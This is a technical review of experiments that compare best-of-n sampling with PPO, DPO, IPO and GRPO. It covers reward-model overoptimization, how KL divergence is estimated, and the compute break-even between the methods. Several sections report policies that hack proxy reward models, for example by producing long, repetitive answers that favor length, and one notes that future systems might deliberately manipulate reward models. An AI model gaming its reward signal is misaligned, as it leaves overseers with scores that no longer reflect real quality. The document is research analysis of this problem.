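The two differences are relevant to davidad and Buck's disagreement about whether training breaks the link between impressive answers and sound ones. PPO's larger early gap is what davidad's argument predicts, but its higher peak is not, unless the gold model shares the proxy's mistakes. In the same comments, Rohin Shah expected filtering to suffer more from extreme outputs than reinforcement learning. He reasoned that filtering can reach high scores only by sampling further into the tail, while reinforcement learning can change the process that produces the answers.

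OpenAI had already seen part of this pattern with human judges. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes varying N in best-of-N and the KL coefficient in PPO, then comparing summaries at equal average reward. Labelers judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality, but the PPO policy was further from the base policy in KL. The paper reports this in two sentences and doesn't show the data, so it is weak evidence about how similar the summaries were. It does suggest that the agreement at equal proxy reward did not come from using a gold model.

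### What a KL penalty changed

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues trained the 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several KL penalty coefficients. At any given KL, the penalty produced a higher proxy reward but no measurable improvement in gold reward, which depended only on the policy's KL from its starting point.

The KL penalty affected gold reward much like stopping early. With a strong enough penalty, KL leveled off during training, and gold reward settled at the value an unpenalized run would have at the same KL. Proxy reward was higher than in the unpenalized run at that KL, but gold reward was not. The penalty therefore widened the gap between them, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero in their other PPO runs.

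The interpretation of this result also depends on the matching axis. At equal KL, the penalty makes no difference to gold reward. At equal proxy reward, the penalized policy has lower KL, and both policies lie on the same curve of gold reward against KL. The penalty therefore appears to reduce gold reward before the curve's peak and increase it afterward.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO restrains the size of each update, which also slows the growth of KL from the base policy. The researchers did not know why this restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. One reader in the online discussion had expected a penalty to affect overoptimization differently from early stopping, and found the evidence against that view interesting.

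#### The dispute over penalties

In the comments on his 2022 post, Buck cited the similar curves at equal proxy reward as evidence that reinforcement learning is not especially prone to overoptimization. He doubted that it should change anyone's view of the long-term situation much. LawrenceC agreed with the general point but noted that the PPO policy has a much higher KL at the same proxy reward.

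According to davidad, this was not true with a KL penalty toward the base policy, which he believed OpenAI used in practice. Before the discussion, he had thought the only KL penalty in use was the one that ties PPO to its recent policy. LawrenceC replied by comparing two plots in the paper. Even in the runs with a penalty, PPO had much more KL than best-of-n at a given proxy reward. The forum now shows that davidad no longer endorses his comment.

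The penalty worked in the direction he expected. It raised the proxy reward at each KL, which is the same as lowering the KL at each proxy reward, so it narrowed the difference without closing it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also supports LawrenceC, because the PPO policies in that comparison had a KL penalty. Neither experiment rules out a penalty that closes the difference. The exact optimum needs no more KL than best-of-n, and a better-tuned or longer run might come closer to it.

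Another objection from davidad was about the gold model, which he saw as a stand-in for a person clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. He worried about the gap between that click and the judgment a research group would reach with unlimited time and assistance. This experiment can't measure that gap, whichever axis is used to compare the methods.

### Later experiments with both methods

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences, and the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They mainly studied ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, but an appendix reproduces the original experiment with single reward models. Gold reward again rose and then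 fell under both methods, and larger or better-trained reward models helped.

Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt for best-of-n, a KL of about 8.4 nats, and saw little overoptimization until they deliberately flipped 25% of the preference labels. PPO without a KL penalty overoptimized even with clean labels. The results show that best-of-n, at any n they could run, often didn't reach the KL range where the proxies failed. They don't show that best-of-n is safer at equal KL, because most PPO runs covered a plotted KL range of up to 150.

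That paper measures KL differently for the two methods. It uses the usual formula for best-of-n, but for PPO, Coste and colleagues averaged half the square of log(π/π₀), because the simple estimate was noisy and could be negative. The two estimates agree for small changes, but for large ones it matters whether the squaring is applied to each token or to a whole response, and the paper's formula does not specify this. If it applies to whole responses, a plotted value of 150 means a true KL of at most √300, or about 17 nats, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. That is about twice the KL of best-of-12,500. If the squaring is applied to each token and the results are added up, the true KL could be close to 150, about eighteen times that of best-of-12,500.

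KL penalties also did worse in these experiments than the early-stopping account suggests. With noisy labels and a single reward model, PPO needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and this greatly reduced gold reward. If a penalty only stops a run early, one that stops it at the peak loses no gold reward. So either 0.2 stopped these runs too soon, or the penalty also made the policy worse at a given KL. When the reward came from a cautious ensemble, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no noticeable loss of gold reward.

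Training steps were no better as a common scale. PPO changed the policy more slowly when it trained against the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, so Coste and colleagues extended the run from 3,000 steps to 6,000.

In sample answers from the end of each procedure, best-of-12,500 with a single reward model named the right airport for Seattle but added an irrelevant flight from San Francisco. PPO also named the right airport, then repeated several times that it was a major hub. Coste and colleagues attribute the long, repetitive answers to a reward model that had learned to favor length.

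#### Human preference data

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) moved closer to ordinary practice by training the proxies on human comparisons. The proxies were T5 language models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and the gold model was a larger T5 trained on the same comparisons. The tasks included summarizing Reddit posts and continuing a conversation helpfully. The paper plots best-of-n against n and PPO against KL, so its plots do not allow a comparison at equal KL.

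Gao and colleagues tracked KL and reward over the course of a PPO training run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy in the middle of a run may not be the best one available at its KL, since longer training could find another with the same KL and a higher reward. They instead trained a separate policy for each KL coefficient, for a fixed number of steps that brought it roughly to convergence. If their objection is right, PPO's poor KL efficiency in the original experiment may be partly due to unfinished optimization.

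The tables in the paper do allow a comparison of each method at its best measured setting. The figures below are average gold rewards for single reward models, with the KL coefficient in parentheses:

| Task and proxy size | Best-of-n | PPO, best coefficient | PPO, smallest coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | −0.24 | −0.40 (0.1) | −1.78 (0.01) |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.28 | 1.51 (0.03) | 1.43 (0.01) |
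| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.59 | 1.73 (0.01) | 1.73 (0.01) |
| Conversation, 220 million | 0.60 | 1.43 (0.1) | −0.35 (0.025) |
| Conversation, 770 million | 0.73 | 1.83 (0.05) | 1.51 (0.025) |
| Conversation, 3 billion | 0.81 | 2.32 (0.025) | 2.25 (0.01) |

PPO has the higher gold reward in five of the six rows, which agrees with its higher peak in the original experiment. But best-of-n used only 64 samples for summaries and 32 for conversation, a KL of about 3.2 and 2.5 nats, and had probably not reached its peak. For summaries chosen by a 3-billion-parameter proxy, scores from other reward models with different pretraining were still rising at n = 64. These scores rose about three quarters as much as the proxy's own.

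PPO's results also depend heavily on the penalty coefficient. The "best coefficient" column is based on gold reward, which a developer cannot see. With the smallest proxy on the conversation task, lowering the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.025 reduced PPO's score from 1.43 to −0.35, far below best-of-32. With the largest proxy, 0.025 was the best setting. PPO was better for a developer who could find the right coefficient for their reward model, but best-of-n was less harmful for one who had a weak reward model and would have guessed the coefficient badly.

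Eisenstein and colleagues attribute PPO's reward hacking to its much higher KL. But weakening the KL penalty raised both KL and proxy reward, so their data can't be used to separate the effects of the two.

#### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers mostly reuse the best-of-n half of the design to test new reward models. *APLOT* (2025) plots gold reward against KL for best-of-n with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. It uses a 27-billion-parameter gold model and 300 prompts unlike those in training. Its PPO results are in a separate table and share no axis with the best-of-n results.

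*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses best-of-n on small Gemma models, with up to 405 samples per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5 nats. Of the three reward models compared, the standard one gave the highest proxy scores to the responses it selected, but those responses received the lowest scores from the gold model. Matching two methods on proxy reward is therefore meaningful only when both optimize the same reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

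Monteiro Paes and colleagues plotted the methods together, and PPO and GRPO fell well below best-of-n, so the difference in KL efficiency is not limited to the GPT-3 models of 2022. But their result concerns the reward being optimized, so it cannot show whether PPO still overoptimizes at a higher KL or still reaches the higher gold peak. None of these later papers tests whether the curves cross at equal proxy reward, as they did in the original experiment.

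### Limits of the experiment

An example in the appendix of Gao and colleagues shows how fallible both reward models can be. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had 12 million parameters:

| n | Answer that best-of-n returned | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
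| 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With more sampling, wrong answers replaced the correct one, and the gold model scored the last of them higher. Gao and colleagues point out that individual questions do not follow the clean trend of the averages. Averaging removes the noise, but not any consistent errors in the gold model's scores.

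Such mistakes could favor PPO and account for part of its higher gold peak. The proxies and the gold model were all GPT-3 models, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's choices, so they may overrate some of the same responses. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the synthetic setting might not transfer to real ones. Best-of-n can exploit a shared error only if the base policy already produces the overrated response, whereas PPO can train the policy to produce it often.

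Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of the same problem. They used PaLM-2, a Google model not trained on their preference data, as a second judge to compare responses. Its comparisons showed more reward hacking in the PPO policies than their gold model did, with win rates falling as KL rose. They concluded that a judge trained on the same preferences as the proxies can overestimate performance. Nobody has applied a second judge of this kind to the original runs, so the size of PPO's advantage at its peak is uncertain.

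The experiment also tested only one configuration of PPO, varying only the KL penalty. In the comments on Buck's post, Paul Christiano wrote that the comparison between unpenalized reinforcement learning and filtering depends on the details of gradient descent. He thought the two seemed quite similar in practice and was unsure which would perform better. A different learning rate or batch size could change how much KL divergence PPO incurs per unit of proxy reward, and therefore the point at which it overtakes best-of-n.

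Gao and colleagues used only one set of prompts, although they saw visually similar results in WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions using a browser. Their policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They expected that more capable systems might one day do so, which could break the trends, so they advised caution in extrapolating the curves.

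## Experiments comparing training algorithms at equal KL

Researchers can calculate the KL of best-of-n from n with a formula, but they have to measure the KL of a trained policy. When both methods in a comparison change the model's weights, researchers can measure both KLs in the same way, and the accuracy of the comparison depends on that measurement.

### Measuring the KL of a trained policy

Computing the KL exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so researchers instead sample responses from the trained policy and average log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over them. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that this estimate is correct on average but noisy, and that it can even be negative, which a true KL never is.

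The tilted policy for normally distributed rewards shows how noisy KL estimates can be. Its log ratios have a standard deviation of √(2·KL). At 0.5 nats, 31% of its responses have a negative log ratio. At 10 nats, an average over 256 responses has a standard error of about 0.3 nats. Real policies can be noisier, because the log ratio of a long response adds up random differences from hundreds of tokens. Plots against root-KL distance are also biased, because the square root of a noisy estimate is too low on average.

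Many software libraries add π₀/π − 1 to each log ratio, a correction that John Schulman proposed in 2020. The extra term averages zero and makes every value non-negative, but Amini and colleagues show that its variance can be unbounded. In the normal example at 10 nats, the term has a standard deviation of about 22,000, nearly all of it from responses too rare to appear among 256 samples. Without those responses, the term averages close to −1, so the estimate is almost 1 nat too low.

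A better estimator computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, then adds up the results. This removes the noise from sampling a single token at each position. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased and never noisier than the plain average. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had already used it in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, although Amini and colleagues describe it as absent from the literature.

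The choice of estimator also affects training. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, and the models trained with the better estimate of the KL penalty's gradient more often had the highest reward for their KL. Two laboratories running the same algorithm could therefore get different reward–KL curves if their code estimates the penalty differently.

Some papers report KL as an average per token instead of a sum over the response. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) notes that the KL of a whole response equals the expected sum of its token-level KLs. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for catalytic materials, divides the log ratio by response length and calls the result equivalent to an estimate for the sequence. For a 200-token response, the result is 200 times smaller than the sequence estimate. Averaging can change which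 policy looks closer to the base. A policy that writes 100 tokens at 0.10 nats each has a KL of 10 nats, and one that writes 300 tokens at 0.05 nats each has a KL of 15 nats, so the second is closer per token but farther in total. Such cases are not rare, because preference training often makes responses longer.

These errors matter most when a plot also includes best-of-n. The best-of-n formula can only overstate KL, while Schulman's estimator tends to understate it at high KL and a per-token average understates it by far more. All three errors make the trained policy look more KL-efficient relative to best-of-n than it is. Sampling settings can add another mismatch. If best-of-n samples from the base policy at temperature 0.7, the formula gives its KL from that sharpened distribution, not from the base policy at temperature 1.

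### Online and offline training on the same preferences

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of using the same set of preference pairs. The offline method trained the policy directly on the pairs. The online method first trained a proxy preference model on the pairs, then used it to label new pairs of responses sampled from the current policy.

Both methods used the IPO loss, which takes the same difference of log ratios as DPO and penalizes its squared distance from a fixed target, 1/(2β). Tang and colleagues used a default β of 0.1, which makes the target 5. They chose IPO over PPO because PPO needs fresh samples and has no obvious offline version.

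The policies and proxies were T5 models with 770 million parameters. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabeled four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The same model judged the trained policies by their win rates on 2,048 prompts against a fixed opponent. This opponent was hard to beat because it was a policy trained online against the gold model itself.

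With both methods, win rate rose and then fell as KL increased on all four datasets. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given KL, and its peak was higher on every dataset. The gap between peaks was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Tang and colleagues present the win rates in plots without a table, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

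Differences in tuning probably don't explain the gap. The online runs used one fixed configuration, while the offline results pooled a sweep over three learning rates, three values of β, and 4,000 or 20,000 training steps. The online configuration had been tuned extensively on summaries, but the gap was also large for helpfulness, a task on which the configuration had not been tuned.

Matching the methods on KL did not match them on samples or compute. At 32 pairs per step, an online run of 4,000 steps generated 128,000 new pairs, or 256,000 responses, while an offline run generated none. The online method also had to train a proxy and run it on every pair. Tang and colleagues say that they did not prioritize compute in the comparison, so their result shows that online training performs better at a given KL but does not establish that it would at a given number of GPU-hours.

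### Loss functions for direct alignment

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places the offline methods DPO, IPO and SLiC in a larger family whose members differ only in the convex function they apply to β times the difference of log ratios. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO the squared loss and SLiC the hinge loss. Other functions from the classification literature give new algorithms, and the paper tests three of them.

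On a summarization task with an 11-billion-parameter gold model, the curves of win rate against KL were similar for all six losses, peaking at about the same height and KL. However, the best β was about 1 for the squared loss and a truncated version of it, and about 10 for most of the others. Comparing the losses only at β = 1 might therefore have made the squared loss seem better, when the others only needed a different setting. Papers can also define β differently for the same loss. The target for IPO is 1/β in this paper and 1/(2β) in the comparison of online and offline training.

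In a 2024 study of direct alignment, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. In place of a gold model, they used GPT-4 to compare each policy's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts. With that few prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighboring runs are unreliable.

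Win rate again rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked after a quarter of a pass through the data, or about 23,000 pairs, and got worse while KL kept growing. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL and a lower win rate than the larger models. IPO overoptimized less than DPO and SLiC, and hardly at all with the largest model, but it also reached lower KL at the same β. Given the similar curves in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, much of IPO's apparent robustness may come from staying at lower KL on the same curve.

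Rafailov and colleagues then fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of KL, with win rate in place of gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula, so the result supports using d as the axis more than it supports the logarithm. The fitted constants are not comparable with those for gold reward, because a win rate cannot exceed 100%.

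They also tested whether length alone explained overoptimization, since DPO tends to produce longer and longer answers. Adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. The penalized model had higher length-corrected win rates but did worse than the unpenalized one at low KL.

In the same paper, Rafailov and colleagues used a regression to predict each response's log ratio, the quantity whose average is the KL, from the response's length alone. Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model and in runs with small KL budgets. A few nats of KL may therefore reflect mostly a change in length for one model and something more useful for another.

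### Comparing at equal penalty coefficients

Brown and colleagues compared PPO with a new algorithm, KL-regularized Q-learning (KLQ), in two ways, which gave different results. KLQ estimates how much reward, net of the KL penalty, each possible next token will bring. This estimate is τ · log(π/π₀) plus a value for the text so far, where τ is the KL coefficient, so fitting it to observed rewards also updates the policy π.

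One comparison of KLQ and PPO used 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, trained on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues with several values of τ. On plots of proxy reward against final KL, the two algorithms were nearly indistinguishable. GPT-4o mini then compared answers from KLQ and PPO models trained with the same τ, and KLQ won more often at every τ on both datasets.

Training two algorithms with the same τ does not guarantee that they end at the same KL. Both aim at the same optimum, the tilted policy for that τ, so perfect runs would produce the same model. Real runs stop short of it, possibly at different distances from the base policy. Suppose both algorithms share the same curve of answer quality against KL, which peaks at 10 nats, and at some τ one ends at 10 nats and the other at 20. The judge will prefer the first model's answers, although the algorithms are equally good at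 any given KL. Comparing runs that ended at the same KL would rule this out.

A comparison at equal τ is still useful to a developer who wants to swap algorithms without retuning. But the evidence here is thin. Each win rate comes from 32 prompts, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points, and the published intervals cover only 80%.

#### GRPO and the missing penalty

Many recent studies use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which replaces PPO's value function with a comparison among several responses sampled for the same prompt. Each response's score is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because the division rescales the rewards, a KL coefficient of 0.04 is equivalent to 0.02 on the original scale for a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and to 0.004 for one with a standard deviation of 0.1. The same GRPO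 coefficient can therefore impose different effective penalties even across prompts in one run.

*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives an objective that averages the KL term over each response's tokens, so its logged KL values can't be compared with the sums in the studies above. Other papers leave out the KL penalty. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) treats the penalty as part of GRPO's original formulation but compares its method with GRPO's clipped term alone.

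Whether removing the penalty does harm depends on the task:

- *AGPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a variant of GRPO. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 77.2% with no penalty, 76.8% with a coefficient of 0.0005 and 76.3% with 0.001. Without the penalty, however, performance declined noticeably over hundreds of training steps.
- In *Where to Look* (2026), models had to move to a target viewpoint. GRPO lowered the success rate from 24.8% to 15.0% with a coefficient of 0.05, and to 9.4% with 0.01.
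- *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when the reward came only at the end of a task. But this penalty measured divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch, not from a base policy.

These experiments compare coefficients rather than policies with the same measured KL, so their results cannot show how GRPO ranks against other algorithms at equal KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did compare GRPO at equal KL, but only on proxy reward.

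### Why some KL is more useful

An experiment at equal KL can rank algorithms for a given drift from the base policy, but it doesn't explain why one algorithm's drift improves the answers more. Tang and colleagues looked for the cause of the online advantage by changing one factor at a time and replotting the curves.

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it sees a wider variety of responses. They saved all the pairs from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since the starting weights and the updates are the same. Training on them in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where the result came close to online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The advantage of online training seems to come from training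 the policy on responses similar to those it currently writes.

Offline training barely improved on the base policy even when both responses in every pair came from the finished online policy, which produced better responses. Pairs with one response from the base policy and one from an early online checkpoint worked much better than pairs from an early and a late checkpoint.

Online policies wrote better answers than offline policies, even though they were less accurate at ranking answers. Used as their own reward models, online policies ranked less than about 50% of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for offline policies. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between ranking accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC.

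Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly. Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with simple fine-tuning on the preferred response of each pair. Online training kept its advantage on two of three datasets, but training on shuffled online data now did about as well. The order of the data therefore matters for IPO but apparently not for this simpler loss, so no single explanation covers both.

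#### What offline losses leave free

Preference pairs don't cover most possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely relative to the base policy. A policy can meet this condition by splitting its probability between A and B, or by putting almost all of it on C, which nobody has rated.

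The β in an offline loss is meant to prevent such drift, but it acts only on the responses in the dataset. *Generalized Preference Optimization* shows that, for small changes, the loss contains a penalty on the squared difference of log ratios. Following this penalty's gradient reduces KL if the pairs come from the current policy, but may not if they come from a fixed dataset. In the summarization experiments, the penalty and KL moved together while the policy was near the base, with KL ranging from about 0.3 to 30 nats. With a small β, the policy moved further away and the relationship weakened.

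Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, try to correct this without generating new responses. They multiply each pair's loss by π/π₀ for both responses, so pairs the current policy is likely to write count for more. The fixed data can then stand in for fresh samples, provided the base policy can write everything the trained policy writes. They cap the weights, which can become enormous.

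The experiments tested IS-DPO on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. With β at 0.01, the performance of DPO and most of its regularized variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO settled at a KL of about 30 nats (a root-KL distance of about 5.5) and did not decline, nor did χPO, the method with the added chi-squared penalty. With β at 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the base policy than the other methods and had a higher win rate, so it does more than tighten the KL penalty.

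The figure of 30 nats is uncertain. The paper's appendix gives Schulman's estimator with the ratio in the added term inverted. This is probably a misprint, but if the code has the same error, a plotted value of 30 nats means a true KL of at most about 3.3 nats. Nguyen and colleagues also measured win rates at a temperature of 0.7 with unlikely tokens removed, so the policy they scored differs somewhat from the one whose KL they estimated.

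On Anthropic's dialogues, with β set to 0.05 for every method, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers over the dataset's answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 67.2% for χPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, χPO did slightly better than IS-DPO, 6.9% to 6.3%. Both comparisons again use equal coefficients.

Nguyen and colleagues liken IS-DPO to early stopping, because the importance weights shrink as the policy moves away from the dataset, which makes the updates smaller. Comparing IS-DPO with ordinary DPO stopped at the same KL would show whether the weights also lead the policy to better answers or only have the effect of stopping training in time.

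## Measurements of samples and compute

Matching methods on samples or compute accounts for the resources used to produce each policy, which comparisons at equal KL leave out. When one method is best-of-n, the result of the comparison also depends on how many prompts the system will answer.

### Paying once or on every prompt

Let T be the cost of training a policy, c the cost of generating one response and s the cost of scoring it. Over M prompts, the totals are

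Trained policy: T + M·c

Best-of-n: M·n·(c + s)

These are equal when

M = T / [n(c + s) − c]

If scoring takes little compute, the break-even number of prompts is T / [(n − 1)·c]. Best-of-n uses less total compute than training below that number and more above it.

T includes the samples that training itself consumes. If training generates K responses, and each costs f times as much as an ordinary response because of the updates, then T = f·K·c and

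M = f·K / (n − 1)

The compute per response cancels out of the break-even calculation. Setting f to 1 matches the methods on samples instead of compute. A run with 150,000 training responses then breaks even with best-of-16 after 10,000 prompts. With f = 4, it breaks even after 40,000 prompts.

Reward model training also cancels, because both methods need a reward model. Failed runs and searches for good settings do not cancel and can make T several times larger. The formula does not measure quality, so one method may still give better answers at the break-even point.

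### Two early comparisons

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared best-of-n sampling with PPO on a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a text-based web browser. Both methods started from a model trained to imitate human demonstrations and optimized the same reward model. Labelers preferred best-of-64 to the starting model 68% of the time, and the PPO model to the starting model 58% of the time.

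Best-of-64 also used about 64 times as much compute per question, which Nakano and colleagues give as one possible reason for its lead. Another is that the web is unpredictable, so it helps that 64 attempts can visit many more websites and that the reward model then scores each answer using what that attempt found. The second advantage would not apply to tasks without a browser.

PPO gave some benefit when compute per question was limited, but no significant benefit when combined with best-of-n, so the final systems left it out. A developer can also use compute for a larger model instead of more samples. For three compute budgets, the efficient choices in those systems were best-of-4 with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 with 13 billion and best-of-64 with 175 billion. A strict comparison at equal compute would let best-of-n vary both model size and n.

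Two years later, PPO came out ahead in a study of general instructions. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policies, some on labels from crowdworkers and some on labels from 13 simulated annotators, which were prompted OpenAI models. They measured how often judges preferred each policy's answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model:

| Policy | Win rate, human labels and judges | Win rate, simulated labels and judges |
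|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| DPO | not tested | 46.8% |

Each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so PPO's lead over best-of-n is suggestive at most. The best n was only about 16, and with human labels best-of-16 did as well as best-of-1,024.

The value of extra samples depended on noise in the labels. When Dubois and colleagues flipped 25% of the simulated labels to imitate inconsistent people, the win rate of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased. Without the flips, it kept rising. With consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the results with human labels. A developer who tested only on consistent labels would have drawn far too many samples and chosen the wrong method.

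The paper gives enough detail to work out when PPO breaks even with best-of-16. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 steps, which took less than two hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Each step used 512 responses, so reaching the peak took 20,000 to 41,000 responses. On the same machine, best-of-16 took about four hours for 20,000 prompts, or 0.045 seconds per response. At that rate, the machine could generate 160,000 responses in two hours, or about four for each training response in an 80-step PPO run. Measured by compute time, PPO therefore breaks even after at most 10,700 prompts. Measured by number of responses, it breaks even after 1,400 to 2,700 prompts.

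These figures are favorable to PPO because they hold only if the developer knows when to stop training. The full run had 390 steps and generated about 200,000 responses. PPO's answers were also longer, averaging 683 characters after 40 steps, compared with 278 for the starting model. Best-of-16 therefore generates roughly 6.5 times as much text per prompt as PPO, although it generates 16 times as many responses.

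The difference between DPO and PPO also depends on whether it is measured in samples or compute. DPO generated no responses during training, but it took up to three hours on four GPUs. This is at most 12 GPU-hours, compared with at most 16 for PPO.

A developer can also try to run best-of-n only during training, by fine-tuning the model on the responses that best-of-16 selects. This method, expert iteration, had a win rate 3 to 6 points below that of best-of-n.

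### How many base samples one trained sample is worth

Comparing compute at equal quality requires the exchange rate, which is the smallest n at which best-of-n from the base model matches one sample from the trained model. The most complete measurement comes from text-to-image models. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a public version trained with Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to image generation. The training reward came from an object detector that checks whether an image has the requested objects, counts, colors and positions.

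The test used 398 new prompts. An image counted as correct only if both a vision-language model and a detector passed it. Bhatnagar fixed the main choices, including n = 16 for the primary test, before generating any test images.

| Policy | Correct images |
|---|---|
| Base model, one image | 41.2% |
| Base model, best-of-16, practical picker | 58.8% |
| Base model, best-of-32, practical picker | 60.3% |
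| Trained model, one image | 68.0% |
| Base model, best-of-16, perfect picker | 75.6% |
| Trained model, best-of-16, practical picker | 77.8% |

With a perfect picker, which finds a correct image whenever there is one, the exchange rate was 7.5 (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). The practical picker was a different vision-language model that answered one yes-or-no question per image. With this picker, best-of-16 was 9.3 points behind a single image from the trained model, and best-of-32 was still behind. The base model had usually produced a correct image, but the picker often chose an incorrect one.

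Selecting images with the training reward worked no better. On the 258 prompts that this reward could score, best-of-16 was correct 43.2% of the time, while a single image from the model trained on the same proxy was correct 54.6% of the time.

The gap was smaller when people judged the images than in the primary test. In two checks, they compared the picker's choice from 16 base images with one trained image, and best-of-16 trailed by 5.5 and 6.5 points. On the images from the first check, best-of-16 trailed by 10.8 points under the detector and led by 0.5 points under the vision-language judge. The detector, which resembles the training reward, missed more of the correct base images. The vision-language judge, which resembles the picker, passed 35% of the picker's wrong choices and 19% of the wrong trained images. An automatic judge that shares errors with one method's proxy can therefore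 favor that method, as a gold model can.

The exchange rate also varied between types of prompt. On the 79 prompts that asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person looking through eight base images found a correct one 52% of the time, while one trained image was correct 92% of the time. On the other 319 prompts, three base images were enough to match one trained image. The average of 7.5 is not accurate for either group, and it would have been higher if the test set had included more position prompts.

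The base model almost never solved some of the prompts. In up to 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved 3 that the trained model did not. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved half of those 20.

Generating an image took 1.75 seconds on an A100 GPU and scoring it took 0.04 seconds, so best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds per prompt. Compared with best-of-16, a trained model saves 1,000 GPU-hours over about 134,000 prompts. Training the Flow-GRPO model took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so it must serve about 268,000 prompts to save as much compute as its training used.

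At that point, the trained model still gives more correct images. To compare the two at equal quality, we can assume a perfect picker that uses no compute. Best-of-8 then slightly exceeds the exchange rate, and training breaks even after 294,000 prompts per 1,000 GPU-hours. On prompts without a position, where a perfect picker needs only about four images, training breaks even after 686,000 prompts per 1,000 GPU-hours.

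### Giving both models many attempts

For language models, most of the evidence comes from a different comparison, on mathematics and programming problems. A program can check each answer to these problems, so developers can train on correctness instead of a learned reward. Researchers report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This equals the accuracy of best-of-k with a selector that picks a correct answer whenever there is one.

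Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had tens to hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent.

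The k at which the curves cross can be larger than the exchange rate but never smaller, because the trained model also gets k attempts, and extra attempts can only help it. Suppose training raises the success rate from 10% to 60% on half the problems and lowers it from 1% to zero on the rest. The trained model solves 30% of the problems on average with one sample, and the base model needs eight samples to match that. When both models get k attempts, the base model does not overtake the trained model until k = 18.

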